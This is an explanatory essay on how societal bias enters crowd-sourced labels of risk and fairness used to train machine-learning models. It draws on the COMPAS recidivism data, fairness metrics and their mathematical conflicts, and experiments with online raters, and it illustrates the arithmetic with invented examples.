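# Crowd judgements of risk and fairness as training labels: how societal bias gets in, why averaging does not remove it, and how to audit the labels

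## What a crowd label is and what counts as bias in it

A crowd label combines many non-experts' answers to the same question about a case. These people usually work online for a small fee. Developers train machine-learning models on cases paired with such labels, and with enough examples a model can label new cases. Much of this labelling is uncontroversial, such as marking which photographs contain a bicycle. But developers and researchers also ask crowds to judge questions about people, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, whether an applicant would succeed in a job, or whether a decision was fair. People answering these questions draw on their beliefs about race, sex, age and class, and a model trained on their answers can reproduce those beliefs.

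Developers use crowd labels mainly to save money. Expert labels are usually too expensive to collect in bulk (Lazier, Thirmuruganathan and Anahideh, 2023, *Fairness and Bias in Truth Discovery Algorithms*), and developers built ImageNet and MS COCO, two standard image collections, from crowd labels. The developer writes a short description of each case and posts it on a marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, where several people, the raters, read it and pick an answer. Some developers first screen the raters with "golden tasks", which are cases whose right answer the developer already knows. Since raters disagree, the developer also needs an aggregation rule to turn their answers into one label. The simplest is majority vote. Suppose 20 raters read about a man of 24 who faces a burglary charge and has three earlier convictions, and 13 of them predict that he will reoffend.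 Majority vote labels the case "will reoffend" and discards the other seven answers. A model trained on thousands of such labels gets better at matching the majority's answer, even when that answer is wrong.

### Galton's ox

The "wisdom of the crowd" is the idea that a crowd can judge better than most of its members. The standard example is a competition at a cattle show in Plymouth, where visitors guessed what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The statistician Francis Galton analysed the 787 legible cards in *Vox Populi* (1907) and reported a median guess of 1,207 pounds and a true weight of 1,198. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) went back to the worksheets and found that he had copied both figures slightly wrong. The median was 1,208 pounds, the true weight was 1,197, and the mean guess was exactly 1,197. A quarter of the visitors had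 guessed about 1,162 pounds or less and another quarter about 1,236 or more, but their errors cancelled in the average.

Galton's crowd answered a question that a scale could check, and he thought the guesses were "unbiassed by passion". The crowd also included butchers and farmers. When Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, objected that this was a crowd of experts, Galton replied that he had inferred the presence of many non-experts but had no facts to test the inference. A paid rater with one paragraph about a stranger's criminal record is in a different position. A developer can check a prediction of reoffending, imperfectly, against police records two years later, but there is no comparable measurement of whether an applicant is "suitable" or a decision is fair. Averaging also cancels errors only if they point in different directions. If most raters overestimate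 the danger from the same group, their shared bias remains in the average.

### COMPAS and the Broward County data

Much of the evidence on crowd judgements of people comes from one set of court records. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool made by Northpointe, now equivant, scores a defendant's risk of committing another crime from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 for people in Broward County, Florida, matched them with later criminal records, and explained its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. It counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, leaving out traffic tickets and some minor violations. If every score above "low" is treated as a prediction of a new arrest, ProPublica's counts for 7,214 defendants show that COMPAS was correct for 64 percent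 of Black defendants and 67 percent of white defendants, but its errors differed by race. Among people with no new arrest, 45 percent of Black defendants had a higher-risk score, against 23 percent of white defendants. Among people with a new arrest, 48 percent of white defendants had a low score, against 28 percent of Black defendants. The data became a standard resource for testing ideas about fairness. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, counted 81 articles on fairness that used them, and Julia Dressel and Hany Farid drew on them when they asked online raters to predict reoffending.

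### Measuring errors on a table of 200 people

An invented example illustrates the usual measures. A crowd labels 100 people in group A and 100 in group B as high or low risk. Two years later, the developer checks who has been arrested since.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, label "high risk" | 40 | 16 |
| New arrest, label "low risk" | 10 | 4 |
| No new arrest, label "high risk" | 10 | 4 |
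| No new arrest, label "low risk" | 40 | 76 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The recorded outcome is what happened afterwards, according to the records. A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the recorded outcome occurred, which is 50 percent in A and 20 percent in B. Accuracy is the share of labels that match the recorded outcome. It is 80 percent in A, 92 percent in B and 86 percent overall.

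Accuracy combines two kinds of mistake that harm different people. The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest whom the crowd labelled high risk. That is 10 of 50 in A, or 20 percent, and 4 of 80 in B, or 5 percent. The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom the crowd labelled low risk. That is 10 of 50 in A and 4 of 20 in B, or 20 percent in both.

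The demographic parity gap is the difference between the groups in the share of people labelled "high risk", regardless of outcomes. Here it is 50 percent minus 20 percent, or 30 percentage points. A developer can compute it without outcome records, so it is useful for many crowd labels, but it is a poor measure of bias by itself. Perfect labels for these 200 people would have the same 30-point gap, since 50 people in A and 20 in B have a new arrest. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, add that a decision-maker can close such a gap by choosing people carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages match.

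They proposed equalized odds instead, which requires that the label not depend on group among people with the same outcome. For a yes-or-no label, this means that the groups have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Perfect labels always meet this condition. The labels in the table don't, because the false positive rates are 20 and 5 percent.

The same arithmetic works for a single rater. Goel and Faltings (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Fairness, Diversity and Budget Constraints*, describe each rater by two tables of error rates, one per group, and call the rater unbiased if the tables are identical. The developer needs cases with known outcomes from both groups to fill in the tables.

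### Why the measures conflict

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people labelled "high risk" who go on to have a new arrest. In the example it is 40 of 50 in group A and 16 of 20 in group B, or 80 percent in each. Equal PPV across groups is called predictive parity, and it means a judge could read "high risk" as the same warning for either group. Northpointe defended COMPAS on this ground, while ProPublica attacked it over unequal error rates. Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a tool with predictive parity could not also have had equal error rates, because the base rates differed between the groups.

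The proof is a piece of bookkeeping. Call the base rate p, the false positive rate FPR and the false negative rate FNR. The crowd correctly labels p × (1 − FNR) of the whole group as high risk. For every correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the share of the group that wrongly carries the label, and dividing by 1 − p, the share with no new arrest, gives the false positive rate:

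FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for group B it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. Only the first factor differs, and it depends only on the base rate. So if PPV and the false negative rate are the same in both groups, the false positive rates must differ, unless the labels are perfect (PPV = 1) or miss every new arrest. A developer who insists on making one measure equal across the groups must accept a difference in another, as relabelling group B shows.

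| | Label "high risk" | PPV | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Group B, original labels | 20 | 80% | 5% | 20% |
| Group B, changed to meet equalized odds | 32 | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Group B, changed to close the parity gap | 50 | 40% at best | 37.5% at best | 0% at best |

Meeting equalized odds this way puts a false warning on 12 more people in group B and helps nobody in group A. Making fewer mistakes in group A would be better, but that takes better information about the people in it. Leaving the labels alone also does harm if "high risk" leads to detention, because a person in group A who would have had no new arrest is then four times as likely to be locked up as such a person in group B.

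In Broward County the base rates were closer together, 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, but the conflict was still severe. Chouldechova calculated that giving Black defendants the same PPV and false positive rate as white defendants would raise their false negative rate from 28 percent to around 70. Both base rates are too high. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had kept 998 recidivists who entered the data too late for a two-year follow-up, while dropping the non-recidivists from the same months. Removing those recidivists lowers the overall rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. It also changes PPV, but not the false positive rates, which are calculated only from people without a new arrest. Chouldechova's algebra applies when the two base rates differ, whatever their level.

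### Three things that go by the name of bias

A gap in any of these measures does not show what caused it. At least three different causes are called bias, and correcting one may not correct the others.

The most familiar kind of bias is a direct effect of group, in which raters change their answer when only the person's race, sex or other group changes. A developer can measure it with a paired-profile test, which shows raters profiles that are identical except for the group. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) write in *Systemic Discrimination* that economists usually define discrimination this way, but they think the definition is too narrow.

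Raters can also produce a gap without knowing anyone's group, by relying heavily on facts that differ between groups. Prior convictions are the main example. Dressel told Popular Science, in *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing*, that Black Americans are more likely to have prior crimes on their record, and that this most likely caused the unequal error rates. Hiding race does not help much if other details carry the same information, a problem Hardt and colleagues call "redundant encodings".

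People disagree mainly about whether this reliance counts as bias. If prior convictions predict new arrests as well as the raters suppose, using them makes the labels more accurate. If the raters give them too much weight, the resulting error falls mostly on the group with more convictions. Even a fact that predicts well can result from earlier unfair treatment. Bohren and colleagues call disparities that arise this way systemic discrimination. In one of their experiments, hiring managers rated résumés with distinctively Black names about as highly as résumés with white names when the work histories were comparable, so a paired-profile test alone would have found almost no disparity. The researchers then gave some of the Black-named résumés the work histories that would result from discrimination documented in an earlier study. Managers rated these about a fifth of a standard deviation lower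 than the white-named ones, although they knew why the work histories differed.

The remaining problem is that police records count arrests, which depend on where the police patrol and whom they stop as well as on who offends. Chouldechova cites FBI figures that police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes, so many offenders never appear in the records. If the police miss offenders equally often in both groups, the comparison between groups may still be valid. Fabris and colleagues warn that this is doubtful for COMPAS, and that a model can look fair when judged by recorded outcomes without being fair when judged by actual offending.

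Uneven policing can hide a large difference in error rates. Suppose that in the invented example 60 people in each group actually reoffended, and the police caught 50 of them in group A but only 20 in group B. The recorded false negative rate is 20 percent in both groups. But the crowd labelled only 20 people in group B as high risk, so it missed at least 40 of the 60 actual reoffenders there, or 67 percent. In group A it missed at most 20 of 60, or 33 percent. In this case, policing alone would have created the difference in base rates that made the fairness measures disagree.

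Anyone collecting crowd labels about people therefore has to watch for all three causes throughout the project. They first choose the question, then design the rating task (what the raters see and how they answer), and then decide who the raters will be and how many to use. Next they set the rule for combining the answers, audit the labels, and train and test a model. The question matters a lot because it determines whether there will be any recorded outcome to compare the labels with.

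## Choosing the question: a prediction, a description or a judgement of what is fair

Before recruiting any raters, the developer has to decide what to ask them. For the man of 24 who faces a burglary charge and has three earlier convictions, the developer could ask for a prediction of whether the police will arrest him again within two years, a description of whether his record includes a violent offence, or a moral judgement of whether it would be fair to hold him in jail until his trial. Each question takes a yes or a no, and the training software treats the answers alike. But the developer can check only some of the answers, and the resulting models do different things.

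| Kind of question | What the developer can check the answers against | What the trained model reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Records of what happened later | The raters' expectations |
| Description | The facts of the case | What the raters notice and how they use words |
| Moral judgement | Only other people's judgements | The raters' values, along with their view of the facts |

If raters predict an outcome, the developer can score each rater and drop the inaccurate ones, but only against the outcomes that were recorded. Descriptions are quicker to check, but someone still has to decide what follows from the facts. If raters make moral judgements, the developer can measure only how far they agree, and they may agree because they share a prejudice.

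Many questions mix prediction, description and judgements of what is fair. "Is this applicant suitable?" could mean "Will she do well?", "Does she have the listed skills?" or "Does she deserve the job?", and raters may answer different versions. When their answers differ, the developer cannot tell whether the raters disagree about the applicant or interpreted the question differently.

### Rearrest as a check on predictions of crime

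Raters predict whether someone will "commit another crime", but the records show only arrests. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, call rearrest a biased proxy for reoffending. The records miss many people who reoffend and include some who committed no new crime. A person who spends most of the two years in jail also has little chance to offend, so a clean record is weak evidence of the risk they would have posed if free.

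These errors can make good raters look prejudiced. In the earlier invented example of uneven policing, 60 of the 100 people in each group reoffended, and the police caught 50 of them in group A but only 20 in group B. Suppose a crowd labels exactly those 60 people in each group as high risk. Checked against arrests, the labels are 90 percent accurate in group A and 60 percent accurate in group B. The false positive rate is 20 percent in A (10 of 50) and 50 percent in B (40 of 80). An auditor with only the arrest records would conclude that the crowd was biased against group B. If the developer then paid raters a bonus for matching the records, they would learn to call group A riskier, although the two groups reoffend equally often.

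The developer can at least ask raters to predict a new arrest instead of a new crime, so that the question matches the outcome used to score their answers. The scoring is then fair to the raters. But the model still predicts police behaviour as well as the defendant's, and anyone who uses its output needs to know that.

### Facts plus a rule do not add up to a verdict

A developer who distrusts raters' moral views might ask them only for facts and let a computer apply the rule. Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether this produces the same labels as asking raters whether the rule was broken. They wrote four rules, for office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and comments in an online forum. Each rule banned anything with at least one of three features. For example, a dog broke the rule if it was large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking.

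For each rule, the researchers chose 2,000 images or comments and had 20 Mechanical Turk raters label each item under each version of the task. In the descriptive version, raters marked which of the three features were present without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted any mark as a violation. In the normative version, different raters read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their answer.

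Logically the two versions should give the same result, but raters were harsher when they did not know that they were judging. The share of raters whose answers implied a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points higher in the descriptive version for meals and dogs, and up to 8 points higher for clothing and comments. Labels differed significantly between the two versions for 38 percent of the meals but only 3.5 percent of the comments. Among meals whose features were in dispute, 63 percent had significantly different labels.

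Some of this gap could arise because raters have several chances to make a mistake. A rater who checks for three features and wrongly marks each absent one 5 percent of the time will find a violation in about 14 percent of items that have none. But the raters who knew the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often. The gap remained when the researchers told a third set of raters what the descriptions were for, such as finding clothes suitable for an office. Asking for the features before the verdict made no significant difference either.

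Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that raters give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could hurt someone, whereas a factual mistake only makes a description wrong. This is plausible, but they did not measure raters' motives.

The gap also appeared in models trained on the labels. The researchers trained one set of models on the descriptive labels and another on the verdicts, then tested both on verdicts about new items. The models trained on descriptions were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. The loss of accuracy was about the same as from corrupting 20 to 40 percent of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95 percent of the data. For the forum comments, switching to verdicts improved a small language model by 5.5 percent, while using a larger model with the descriptive labels gained only 2.1 percent.

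This test treats the raters' verdicts as the right answers, which the researchers call an open question. Lenient verdicts are a poor standard if raters are lenient only towards some people. The experiment provides little evidence about that, because the raters judged meals and dogs, not members of protected groups. The researchers also picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so the gaps would probably be smaller in an ordinary collection. Their practical advice holds either way. They recommend publishing the exact question the raters answered and testing any model that will issue verdicts against verdicts collected for that purpose.

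Bail decisions show the same problem with predictions. Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, recruited online raters who said they had served on a jury, and kept the answers of 20 who passed their quality checks. Each rater read descriptions of the same 200 Broward County defendants, estimated how likely each was to commit another crime within two years, and said whether the defendant should get bail. On average, raters granted bail to 43 percent of the people they had themselves called likely to reoffend, but one rater granted it to none and another to 96 percent. Even for people rated "extremely likely" to reoffend, the range was 0 to 77 percent.

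Raters had a financial reason not to do this. The researchers added ten cents to a rater's bonus for each bail decision that matched the later record and deducted ten cents for each that did not. A rater who cared only about the money would have refused bail to everyone they thought likely to reoffend. People differ widely in how much risk they will accept, so a crowd's prediction does not settle who should be detained. If a developer collects predictions, a court or legislature still has to decide how much risk justifies detention.

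### Which facts raters think it fair to use

Some researchers ask the crowd about fairness directly. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) asked 576 Americans whether it was fair to use each of ten kinds of information from the COMPAS questionnaire in bail decisions. The main results come from the 196 Mechanical Turk workers among them.

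| Information about the defendant | Raters who called it fair | Raters who called it unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of job and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Safety of the neighbourhood | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
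| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

None of the ten is race or sex, so the raters were objecting to more than open discrimination. When an earlier group explained its answers, the most common reason by far was whether the information was relevant. Yet nearly all the raters approved of using criminal history, and Dressel thought prior convictions were the most likely cause of the unequal error rates. This should worry a developer who hopes that a crowd will spot unfair inputs.

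The researchers also asked raters to assess eight properties of each kind of information, including whether it was reliable, private, under the person's control or a cause of the outcome. A single statistical model predicted 88 percent of the fairness judgements from these assessments. The researchers infer that people reason alike about fairness and disagree mostly about the facts, especially about what causes what. If they are right, evidence could settle much of the disagreement.

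The inference is weaker than it looks, because a rater who dislikes the use of school grades may call them irrelevant for that reason. In the legal experiments that Balagopalan and colleagues review, people changed their view of the evidence to suit the verdict they were forming. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues checked for this by having a separate group assess the properties without being asked about fairness, and the answers barely changed. But those people could still have formed a moral opinion unprompted, and whether a fact is "relevant for making this decision" is partly a moral question.

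In a follow-up study, *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues (2022) asked 329 Americans to rate how fair it is for a court to use each of eight facts from the ProPublica data, from 1 (unfair) to 7 (fair). Very conservative raters scored the facts about one point higher on average than very liberal ones, and about 1.5 points higher for juvenile offences. Both groups ranked them in nearly the same order, with current charges near the top and race at the bottom, but they differed over how many of the facts a court may fairly use.

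People who had attended a bail hearing scored the use of juvenile records 0.7 to 0.8 points lower than people who had not. This result is based on only about 48 people who had attended, and the survey did not record whether they were there as defendants, victims or lawyers. The analysis tested 80 such associations, of which about four would pass the usual threshold by chance. The political difference is much better supported, since it appeared for seven of the eight facts. Neither result shows that politics or experience caused the views.

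### How discussion and charts change the verdict

People answered these surveys alone. In *Crowdsourcing Perceptions of Fair Predictors for Machine Learning*, van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2019) had 90 raters vote on 11 facts that a model might use to predict reoffending. A third worked alone and the rest worked in groups of three, half of which had an appointed leader. For each fact, a chatbot showed raters a chart of how the fact related to reoffending in the Broward County data and took a private vote. Groups then discussed the fact and voted again if they had disagreed. To check that raters were paying attention, the researchers included invented charts showing that left-handed and tall defendants reoffended more.

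The raters mostly passed that check, with only 13 percent of votes in favour of using handedness, compared with 93 percent for prior charges. A majority rejected using race in both kinds of group, but not among the people working alone. One rater disliked including race but wrote that "the chart doesn't lie". But the chart was based on arrest records, which have all the problems described above.

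When people voted again after discussion, they changed 22 percent of their votes. They changed 30 percent in groups with a leader and 15 percent in groups without one. Groups whose members differed more in age, sex, race and income voted more like the overall majority. That majority was made up of these same raters' votes, so agreement with it is not evidence that diverse groups judge better.

The format of the evidence can also change what raters consider fair. In *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) showed some raters a written summary of the data and others a scatterplot, and analysed answers from 75 people about reoffending and loans. The text made raters less willing to use age, but more willing to use facts about the case, such as prior convictions or the size of a loan, than the scatterplot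 did. In the loan scenario, the fitted model implies that text roughly halved the odds of accepting age and doubled the odds of accepting the loan facts. A developer could therefore change the crowd's judgement of what is fair without changing the data, and might not notice.

Women in this experiment gave an average fairness rating of 53 out of 100 and men gave 65, and people with more education gave lower ratings. The 2022 bail survey found no consistent effect of sex or education in a sample four times as large, so a developer can't count on those differences appearing elsewhere.

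### Which errors raters want to equalise

Since the usual fairness measures conflict, a developer may want to ask the public which one to give up. Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, asked 502 raters to choose between two flawed models for granting bail. In one comparison, the first model had equal false positive rates across races and the second had equal accuracy. The first wrongly denied bail to 35 percent of both Black and white defendants who would have appeared for trial, but was 79 percent accurate for one race and 53 percent for the other. The second was 61 percent accurate for both, with false positive rates of 45 and 24 percent.

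More than half the raters preferred equal false positive rates, whichever race did worse under the unequal model, and fewer than a fifth preferred equal accuracy. The other comparisons were less clear, with no significant preference in nine of the 12 versions of the experiment and at least 24 percent of raters backing each side. Thirty-nine percent of raters described at least one model as largely free of bias but not very fair, in some cases because it made too many mistakes about everyone. In eight of the 12 versions, raters preferred a human judge to either model.

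Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, got a different answer. They showed each rater up to 20 pairs of algorithms, with each algorithm's predictions for ten imaginary people and the true outcomes, and asked which algorithm was more discriminatory. A program chose each new pair to narrow down which fairness measure best fitted the rater's answers. Demographic parity, which ignores outcomes, fitted 80 of 100 raters in the crime scenario and 73 of 100 in the skin cancer scenario.

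The two tasks were different enough to explain the conflict. Harrison and colleagues stated the error rates and asked which model people would prefer to see in use. Srivastava and colleagues showed coloured figures, and counting how many in each group received a bad prediction is easier than working out an error rate. When they displayed the calculated rates to 20 people per scenario, demographic parity still fitted 17 of them for crime, but only 9 for cancer. The easier counting may therefore be part of the explanation, but probably not all of it.

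The measure of fairness people prefer also varies by country. Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,000 people in each of China, France, Japan and the United States about hiring, a prize for student art and an award for employees. The most popular measure in China was equalized odds. In Japan and the United States it was equal opportunity, which requires only that deserving people in each group have the same chance of selection. French respondents most often chose equal numbers from each group, whatever the groups' sizes.

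Most respondents did not understand the options, though. Only 1,533 of the 4,000 got at least half of the eight comprehension questions right, and the analysis kept only those people. About half of the Chinese and Japanese respondents passed, against 28 percent of the Americans and 24 percent of the French. Some of the difference between countries may therefore be due to who was left in the sample. A developer who asks a crowd to choose between fairness measures should expect many raters to choose without knowing what the measures mean.

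### Learning a fairness measure from ratings

A developer can ask the crowd to judge individual cases and work backwards from the answers, instead of asking about formulas. This method starts from individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. Applying the principle requires a number for how different two people are, which the developer can try to learn from the crowd.

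The method begins by describing each person as a list of numbers, such as age in decades and number of prior convictions. The squared distance between two people is then a weighted sum:

distance² = w₁ × (difference in age)² + w₂ × (difference in convictions)²

The weights set how much each difference between people counts. The full version also allows for combinations of features. Suppose Ann is 25 with three convictions, Beth is 45 with three, and Cara is 25 with four. If age is measured in decades and the weights are equal, Ann is closer to Cara, at a squared distance of 1, than to Beth, at 4. But if raters put Ann's and Beth's risk at 4 out of 5 and Cara's at 5, Ann is closer to Beth by their ratings. To match that, 4w₁ must be no greater than w₂, where w₁ is the weight on age and w₂ is the weight on convictions. Every such comparison puts a limit on the weights, and a program searches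 for weights that break as few of these limits as possible.

Wang and colleagues tried three versions of this on their 20 raters' predictions, training on 140 defendants and testing on the other 60. The learned distances were clearly better than the unweighted distance at reproducing which defendants the raters scored alike, but only slightly better at predicting the scores themselves. When the researchers tried one version on COMPAS's own scores, the unweighted distance got 31 to 40 percent of comparisons wrong, depending on how large a difference in scores they required, and the best learned distance got 29 to 38 percent wrong. Neither captured the scores well, since guessing would get about half wrong.

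A more basic problem is that the raters answered a question about reoffending, but the method treats their answers as views about fairness. Suppose Dina matches Ann in age and convictions but belongs to another group, and raters put her risk at 5 because of her group. The ratings now place Ann closer to Beth than to Dina. To fit them, the program must give group membership at least four times the weight of age. The resulting "fairness measure" would include the direct effect of group in its definition of fairness, so it would treat Ann and Dina as dissimilar and permit different treatment.

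### The democratic case for fairness labels

Srivastava and colleagues make a serious argument for asking the public anyway, because algorithmic decisions affect people's lives and those who may be subject to them should help define fairness. Experts have no privileged answer. Chouldechova proves that some fairness measures conflict, but the proof doesn't settle whether a needless detention is worse than a missed offender. If nobody asks the public, a few engineers will make that choice, often without announcing it. Courts already trust lay people on juries with hard moral decisions.

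I think the argument justifies consulting people, but it does not give a majority of paid raters the authority to decide. A survey shows what its respondents think, and a majority can approve of something unjust. In the 2019 voting experiment, the people working alone would have let the model use race. Anti-discrimination law exists partly to protect minorities from that kind of majority. A rater may also see one chart and answer in 20 seconds, whereas jurors hear both sides, follow legal instructions and deliberate, and a higher court can review the result.

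The raters are often not the people affected. Of the 90 raters in that experiment, 13 percent were Black, compared with 51 percent of the defendants whose records they saw. In the 2022 survey, 15 percent of respondents had ever attended a bail hearing in any role. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their raters had no personal stake and might have answered differently if they had.

Recruiting affected people would help, but they are not neutral judges. The 2021 paper by van Berkel and colleagues describes an experiment in which crowd workers judged an algorithm that decided whether they would receive a special qualification. They thought it fairer when it decided in their favour, even if it was severely biased against other groups. People who have been through a bail hearing may know things that other raters do not, or they may resent the outcome, and we cannot tell which from a rating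 on a seven-point scale.

Fairness labels are most useful for finding objections that the developer missed, such as the widespread dislike of questions about school and friends. A minority's objection can matter as much as the majority's approval here, so the developer should keep the individual answers and the raters' reasons. If the labels will be used to decide how a model treats people, someone accountable to those people has to adopt the crowd's view as policy and defend it.

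## Designing the rating task: what crowds did when they predicted reoffending

Once the question is settled, the developer has to decide which facts raters see, whether race is one of them, whether to add a photograph, and whether to tell raters when they are wrong. Several research teams have varied these details while asking much the same question, whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of them also used the Broward County defendants, so their results can be compared.

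### Dressel and Farid's experiment

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, picked 1,000 defendants at random from ProPublica's 7,214 and divided them into 20 sets of 50. They paid each of 400 Mechanical Turk workers a dollar to judge one set, so every defendant had 20 raters. Raters read a paragraph about each defendant that began, for example, "The defendant is a male aged 24." It then gave the charge with a short explanation of the offence, whether it was a felony or a misdemeanour, the number of adult convictions, and the numbers of juvenile felony and misdemeanour charges. Raters then answered the question "Do you think this defendant will commit a crime within 2 years?"

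Raters answered yes or no to whether each defendant would reoffend. After each answer, they saw whether it matched the record, along with their running score. Anyone who finished above 65 percent earned a five-dollar bonus. Three questions with obvious answers caught people who were not reading. A second group of raters judged the same defendants from the same paragraph, with one word added to give the defendant's race.

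The average rater was correct about 62 percent of the time. The majority vote of 20 raters was correct about 67 percent of the time, a modest gain because raters tended to make the same mistakes. COMPAS was correct 65.2 percent of the time on the same people.

In the experiment, 20 untrained people voting together did as well as COMPAS, but the typical individual did slightly worse, and the difference was statistically significant. Newspapers nevertheless reported that untrained people did as well as the software, and, as *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* notes, some legal commentators still cite the experiment to argue that risk tools add nothing to lay judgement.

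The errors differed by race in the same way as those of COMPAS:

| | Crowd, race hidden | Crowd, race shown | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67.0% | 66.5% | 65.2% |
| False positive rate, Black defendants | 37.1% | 40.0% | 40.4% |
| False positive rate, white defendants | 27.2% | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| False negative rate, Black defendants | 29.2% | 30.1% | 30.9% |
| False negative rate, white defendants | 40.3% | 42.1% | 47.9% |

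When raters were not told defendants' race, the majority wrongly predicted a new crime for Black defendants about ten percentage points more often than for white ones. The gap was about 14 points when raters were told. Dressel and Farid found no significant difference between the two versions and concluded that showing race had not affected accuracy or fairness. Each of these false positive rates is based on fewer than 250 defendants, so a change of four points could easily be chance, but the experiment could also have missed a real effect of a few points.

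The crowd and COMPAS also tended to be wrong about the same people. They agreed on 69.2 percent of the defendants, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Together with the accuracy figures, this implies that both were wrong about 185 of the 1,000. If their mistakes had been unrelated, both would have been wrong about roughly 115. The mistakes probably overlapped because the crowd and COMPAS relied on much the same information. Dressel and Farid found that a simple formula using only age and number of prior convictions did nearly as well as COMPAS, which uses 137 pieces of information.

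### How a gap arises when nobody sees race

Raters can apply the same rule to everyone and still make unequal errors, as this invented example shows. Suppose they predict that everyone with a long criminal record will reoffend and that nobody else will. In two groups of 100 people, C and D, 60 percent of those with long records reoffend, as do 30 percent of those with short records. The groups differ only in how many people have long records, with 60 in group C and 40 in group D.

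| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Long record, reoffended | 36 | 24 |
| Long record, did not reoffend | 24 | 16 |
| Short record, reoffended | 12 | 18 |
| Short record, did not reoffend | 28 | 42 |
| False positive rate | 24 of 52, or 46% | 16 of 58, or 28% |
| False negative rate | 12 of 48, or 25% | 18 of 42, or 43% |

No rater in this example reacts to group membership, so a paired-profile test would find no direct effect. A positive label is equally reliable in both groups, since 60 percent of the people who receive it reoffend. But someone in group C who will not reoffend is more likely to have a long record, and so more likely to get a false warning. Dressel gave this explanation of her result in Dartmouth's *Julia Dressel ’17 and Research That Went Viral* (2018).

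The example assumes that a long record predicts reoffending well enough to justify the weight raters give it. Suppose instead that 50 percent of people with long records reoffend, compared with 45 percent of people with short ones. The same rule would still label 20 more people in group C than in group D, but its accuracy would fall from about 65 percent to about 52 percent, so raters would be imposing the unequal burden for almost no benefit over tossing a coin. To find out which situation applies, the developer has to compare raters' predictions with outcomes among people who have similar records.

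### What the votes are worth as probabilities

A developer with 20 answers per case may want to keep more than the majority answer, and may be tempted to record a 90 percent risk when 18 of 20 raters say yes. In *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*, Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) built a "Human Risk Score" from the individual answers that Dressel and Farid collected, to compare with the COMPAS score. Others have used the same answers to test rules for combining ratings.

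Bansak (2019), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, tested whether these vote shares are well calibrated as probabilities, meaning, for example, that about 70 percent of the people given a 70 percent risk go on to reoffend. Bansak sorted the 1,000 defendants into ten bands by vote share and calculated the proportion in each band who had reoffended. He then did the same with the predictions of two statistical models trained on the seven facts that raters had seen.

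The models were much better calibrated than the crowd, which was overconfident. Many defendants received nearly unanimous votes, but their outcomes were less one-sided. The yes-or-no format makes such overconfidence likely. Suppose all 20 raters think a defendant has a 60 percent chance of reoffending. Each has to pick the more likely answer, so all 20 say yes and the vote share is 100 percent. The vote share measures only how many raters put the risk above one half.

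Bansak summarised the damage with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, counted as 1 for reoffending and 0 otherwise:

Brier score = average of (predicted probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A prediction of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the person reoffends and 0.81 if not. With the votes of 20 people read as probabilities, the crowd scored 0.240 whether or not its members saw the defendants' race, while the models scored roughly 0.20 to 0.22. About 48 percent of these defendants reoffended, so predicting 48 percent for everyone would score about 0.25, barely worse than the crowd.

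They were more useful for ranking. The crowd's votes placed a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender about 71 percent of the time, counting ties as half. This is within the models' range on one of Bansak's two uncertainty estimates and slightly below it on the other. A developer who knows the outcomes for some cases could try to convert vote shares into better probabilities. Bansak doubted that this would work well, because defendants in a higher band did not always reoffend more often than those in the band below, particularly when raters had seen the defendants' race. He acknowledged that the small number of defendants in each band may explain some of the irregularity.

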